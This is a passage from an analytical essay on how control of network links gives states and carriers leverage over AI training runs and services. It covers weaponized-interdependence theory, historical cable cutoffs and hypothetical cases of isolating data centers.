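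Whoever sets the limit could also use it to harm a competitor. A limit slightly below what inference needs would make the competitor's service slow or expensive while appearing to be a safety measure. If a regulator could change the limit remotely, its power over AI companies would resemble Roskomnadzor's over Russian carriers. A government can already use simpler tools, such as DPI, to keep its own public from using a chatbot, so a limit would add more to its power over the companies that run the models.

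Taps have their own potential for abuse. The kind Cankaya recommends for the edge of a data center receives all the traffic and forwards it, so anyone who took control of the device could delay the traffic or block it. The operator would also have to keep users' conversations in case inspectors asked about them. Inspectors might never read most of this archive, but a court or an intelligence agency could order the operator to hand it over.

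Some technical choices would reduce these risks. A limiter only has to count data, so the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. A hand-operated switch is harder to misuse from a distance than one that accepts remote commands. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could install its own limiter on the same link, so neither would have to trust the other's equipment. That would protect against a limiter that lets too much data through, but either side could still slow the link by setting its own limiter too low.

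Preventing that would also require legal rules, such as a fixed limit that neither side could change alone and an independent body to settle disputes. The technical proposals do not specify such rules. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect the operator and the inspector to negotiate an exception if a service needs more bandwidth, but do not say who decides if they disagree. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after companies have built it would require even more intrusive measures. Their argument will persuade only those who already consider the danger serious, and it does not address a country's fear that its rival will control the limit.

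## When does control of a link give power over an AI system?

Control of a link gives someone power over an AI system if its owner or users need the link and have no adequate replacement. To win a concession, the controller must also be able to withstand the harm it would suffer from cutting the link, and must convince the other side that the link will stay open if they comply. A state with a single national gateway can often meet these conditions when dealing with its own public, but a carrier rarely can when dealing with one of the largest AI companies.

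### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known theory of this kind of power is "weaponized interdependence", the term political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) use for a state's use of shared economic networks to coerce others. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already are. A state with authority over a hub can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). It can also collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate).

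Their main example of the chokepoint effect is SWIFT, a Belgium-based service that about 11,000 financial institutions use to send one another payment instructions. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. The banks had no comparable alternative, and reconnection became one of Iran's main demands in the negotiations over its nuclear program.

On the internet, the United States relied on the panopticon effect, the ability to spy on traffic that passes through its territory. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) describes Fairview, an NSA program that collected data where submarine cables land in the United States. The program cost $189 million in 2011 and was processing 60 million foreign emails a day by 2012. Even traffic between Brazil and Iran could pass through American territory, because that was often the fastest route.

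The United States did not use the same position to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman give two reasons: the government lacked the legal means to make internet companies exclude others, and several administrations believed an open internet served American business and strategy. To cut others off, a state therefore needs suitable laws and a motive as well as control of a hub. The FCC's 2026 proposal on interconnection with Chinese carriers suggests American policy may be moving away from this restraint.

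The theory does not apply to markets without a dominant hub, such as the oil market, where buyers can turn to many sellers. Iran's gateway is a hub like SWIFT, but long-distance fiber inside the United States has several owners, which makes it more like the oil market.

### Five conditions for leverage

A chokepoint is something that one party depends on heavily, that an outsider controls, and that has poor substitutes, a definition Porcellacchia and colleagues also use. To bargain with it, the outsider must also be able to tolerate its own losses from disrupting service, and its promise to restore service must be credible.

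Whether a substitute for a link is good enough depends on what the link carries. Taiwan's emergency satellite network can carry about 2 Gbps, or 0.0025 percent of the capacity of the island's submarine cables. At 440 bytes per token and 100 tokens per second, the network could stream answers to about 5,700 people at once. It could serve government offices well as a reserve, but it would be useless for synchronous training.

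A party that uses its control of a link can lose business, be sued and face retaliation, sometimes years later. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, gives the example of China, which withheld rare-earth exports from Japan during a dispute in 2010. China appeared to succeed, but in the long run the episode weakened its ability to do the same again.

A promise to restore service matters because a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Pauly reports that American threats have worked only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how researchers count. Pauly attributes many failures to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. The target may fear new demands, punishment from another party, or the consequences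 of the information it reveals by complying. An AI company that let a foreign government inspect its cluster to keep a link open would have all three fears.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested this idea in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* by asking a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. People were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both its threats and its promises. Describing China as more powerful made its threats more believable but its promises less so, while a history of restraint made its promises more believable. The respondents were ordinary citizens, and company executives or heads of government may decide differently.

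The conditions fit into a simple inequality. A target that cares only about expected losses should give in if:

cost of the demand < loss from a cut × (chance of a cut if it refuses − chance of a cut if it complies)

Suppose losing a link would cost a company $100 million. If the company sees an 80 percent chance of being cut off if it refuses a demand and a 10 percent chance if it complies, it should accept a demand that costs up to $70 million. If it thinks a cut is 60 percent likely even after it complies, the limit falls to $20 million. A backup route that halves the loss from a cut also halves the limit.

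How a link is cut also affects whether a promise to restore it is believable. A carrier can restore lit capacity in minutes, and can restore part of it in return for partial compliance with a demand. Someone who breaks a submarine cable cannot offer a quick repair, so physical damage is better suited to punishment than to bargaining. Someone who only wants to stop an AI system does not need to make a believable promise.

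### Criticisms of the theory

Drezner accepts that hubs give states power but argues that this mainly makes them more likely to attempt coercion, without guaranteeing that they will succeed. By 2020, the Trump administration's financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of penalties had changed the behavior of American allies in Europe.

Iran's experience with SWIFT supports both sides of this argument. The 2012 disconnection of Iranian banks helped bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement, which reconnected them, and this shows that a chokepoint can produce a concession. In 2018 the United States left the agreement, and SWIFT again disconnected major Iranian banks under threat of American sanctions. That gave every later target a reason to doubt that a concession would protect it.

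Drezner also warns that commentators call almost anything "weaponized". Writers on cables are similarly loose when they treat a large share of the world's traffic as proof of a chokepoint. They often do this, even though controlling a busy cable gives little power if there are good alternatives to it.

Gjesvik (2022) argues in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence* that the theory assumes too readily that companies will do what their governments want. TAT-14, a transatlantic cable that closed in 2020 after 19 years, belonged to 48 telephone companies, many of them wholly or partly state-owned. Such companies often had close ties to their governments. One person in the industry told Gjesvik about a cable project that ended with two or three months in which "you had to look away while the equipment was installed".

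Google, Meta and other cloud companies now finance most new cables across the Atlantic. They have more freedom to choose routes, they encrypt their traffic, and they have staked their reputations on resisting informal government requests. Gjesvik concludes that governments need these companies' support more than before. Governments can still use court orders and landing licenses, so the change has weakened secret cooperation more than legal compulsion. In many cases, the company training an AI model also controls the link it uses, so no outside party does.

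### Building around a chokepoint

Targets also respond by building new routes. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Brazil sped up its plans for EllaLink, a cable to Europe that avoids the United States. Each of its four fiber pairs has 78 times the capacity of the only earlier direct cable, according to Ortiz Freuler. But EllaLink did not enter service until 2021, so Brazil depended on the older routes for eight more years.

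Countries have responded to this kind of control by building their own links for more than a century. In 1898 and 1899, the United States cut Spain's telegraph cables to Cuba, and Britain used its control of the world's cables against rivals. France, Germany and the United States then built many more cables of their own, often along routes that Britain dominated. Porcellacchia and colleagues find a similar pattern in data that go back to 1850. When military threats around the world rose by one standard deviation, countries on good terms with the leading cable power built about 47 percent more new cable, and countries on bad terms built about 122 percent more. These are correlations, so other causes may explain part of the difference.

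A country that owns a cable can still lose it in a war. Germany opened a direct line to New York in 1900, but Britain cut most of Germany's overseas cables when the First World War began. Germany then had to send its telegrams over lines that Britain could monitor. One of these messages, the Zimmermann Telegram, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States and helped bring the Americans into the war.

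*Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* (2026) argues that "trusted corridors", which exclude some countries and suppliers to avoid rivals, can weaken a network because they leave fewer routes when a cable fails. The EllaLink cable avoided this problem because it added a route without closing any others.

### How links differ from other levers

An AI cluster also needs chips, electricity and someone to administer its machines. Each gives a different party some power over it:

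| Lever | Who usually holds it | Effect on a cluster already running | What the holder can learn | Can the holder run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network links | Carriers and the states along the route | Can isolate or slow it | Traffic patterns, and content if it is unencrypted | No |
| Chip supply | Chipmakers and the states that license exports | Little at first, because delivered chips keep working | How many chips the owner has bought | No |
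| Power supply | The local utility, or the owner of a private plant | Can stop it or force it to use fewer chips | How much electricity it uses | No |
| Cloud administration | The company that operates the machines | Can stop it, slow it or lock out a tenant | Possibly the parameters and users' conversations | Possibly, with access to the parameters |

Other points of control share some features with links. A utility can cut electricity from outside the building, and a state can refuse to export chips across a border. Links are unusual because a party in another country, with no stake in the cluster, can interfere with it after it has started running. That party can cause anything from a slight delay to a complete cut, and can watch the traffic without interrupting it.

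Someone who controls only the link cannot make the model answer a question or change how it behaves. An eavesdropper could copy the parameters from an unencrypted link, but would still need chips to run them. A cloud administrator who can reach the parameters has much more power over the model. A government that wants to use someone else's model would therefore do better to seek that kind of access than control of the link.

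The following five cases are hypothetical. They apply the conditions for leverage to situations in which the same cut would have very different effects.

### Hypothetical case: a training run on one campus

Suppose every carrier that serves an American campus disconnects it while a company is training a model there. The carriers might act on their own initiative or under a government order.

The training run loses nothing in the first hour without its outside link, because the chips exchange gradients inside the campus. Engineers elsewhere can no longer monitor the run, so people on the site have to take over. After a week, the staff may need software or data delivered by hand. This is practical even for a large dataset, since 50 trillion tokens at 5 bytes each take up 250 terabytes, which fit on about a dozen large hard drives.

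Over a year, the company could finish the run and carry a trillion-parameter model out on a portable drive. It could not use the campus to serve the public, or do any reinforcement learning that relied on websites or chips elsewhere. Keeping the training data on site and giving the engineers a satellite link would remove most of the remaining danger. Unless the campus has its own power plant, the electric utility has far more leverage over this run than the carriers do.

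### Hypothetical case: a synchronous run across three states

Suppose a company divides a 100-day training run equally among sites in three American states. It leases dark fiber from one carrier, with a direct link between each pair of sites. The carrier could send technicians to disconnect the strands, a saboteur could cut them, and the president might be able to close the links in wartime under section 706.

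If only one link fails, the two sites it connected can still exchange data through the third. If both links to one site fail, the run stops at the next exchange, and the engineers restart it on the other two sites. An hour at two thirds of the original computing power delays the run by about 20 minutes, plus the time needed to restart. A week delays it by 2.3 days. If the site were cut off from the beginning, the run would take 150 days and still finish within the year. With all three links cut, one site working alone would need 300 days.

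The company could reduce these losses by switching to Decoupled DiLoCo. If the method works for a trillion-parameter model, one 800 Gbps line from another carrier might be enough to reconnect a site.

The carrier could wait for the lease to end and refuse to renew it rather than risk a lawsuit. The company can reduce the threat of non-renewal by getting an option to renew or leasing from a second carrier before it starts the run.

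### Hypothetical case: a country with one gateway

Suppose ten million people in one country use a chatbot that runs abroad, and their government controls the country's only international internet gateway. The government can block the service within minutes, without help from the AI company or any foreign carrier.

Users lose access within the first hour of a government block. After a week, businesses whose software depends on the model have to stop some of their work or find a replacement. After a year, many users may have moved to domestic services and may not return even if the government lifts the block.

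The company loses much less. If it earns $1 per user per month, the block costs it about $14,000 in an hour, $2.3 million in a week and $120 million in a year. The yearly loss would be 0.6 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $20 billion. The company's chips keep working and can serve people elsewhere.

The government therefore has great power over its public's access but only modest bargaining power over the company. If it demanded censored answers or users' conversations, the company would have to consider what other governments might then ask for. A block also hurts the country's economy, although Iran has limited the damage by exempting approved businesses. Satellite terminals and open-weight models on local computers would help some users, but probably not most of the ten million.

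### Hypothetical case: a foreign-owned data center in the Gulf

An American company owns a one-gigawatt data center in the Gulf and uses it to serve customers in Asia, Africa and Europe. A hostile neighbor could damage submarine cables and obstruct their repair, as Iran has threatened to do in Hormuz. The host government could also order its carriers to disconnect the site.

Isolating the data center would require cutting every usable submarine and land route. Customers would then lose their connection at once, but the company could send their requests to another region within the hour if it had spare chips there. After a week, the shortage of spare chips would matter more than the distance. After a year, many customers would probably have signed contracts elsewhere.

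Isolating a cluster could leave its owner with expensive servers that earn nothing. Epoch AI's estimates for a 10-gigawatt cluster imply that the servers cost about $15 billion per gigawatt. If they last five years, isolation would waste about $340,000 of their value per gigawatt in an hour, $58 million in a week and $3 billion in a year. These figures are upper limits, because the chips could still train a model or serve customers inside the country.

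Paying Iran or granting it a political concession would not make the site safe, because the Houthis or a careless ship could still break a cable. Cables that land outside the strait, overland routes with enough capacity, and repair ships already in the Gulf would protect the owner better.

### Hypothetical case: a government that controls the carriers and the only permitted model

Suppose a government owns every carrier and permits only one chatbot, which a state company runs. The government can then disconnect one person, one district or the whole country, and no foreign company or court can stop it. China does not fit this description because it allows several companies to offer models.

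Losing access to the chatbot for an hour is an inconvenience. After a week, someone who needs it for work or school has fallen behind. After a year, that person could lose their job, and people who heard about it might avoid the questions that led to the disconnection. They would do so only if they believed that obeying would keep them connected, so they would have less reason to obey if the government disconnected people at random.

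A government that controls an AI model can already read conversations, shape the answers and refuse particular users. If it also controls the network links, it can block access to other models with filters like those in Russia.

If government offices had come to rely on the chatbot, shutting it down for everyone would hurt the government too, so it would have reason to punish selectively or exempt its officials. Downloaded open-weight models would weaken its control the most. To stop people from using them, the government would have to find the copies on computers in homes and offices, which is much harder than adding a rule to a filter.
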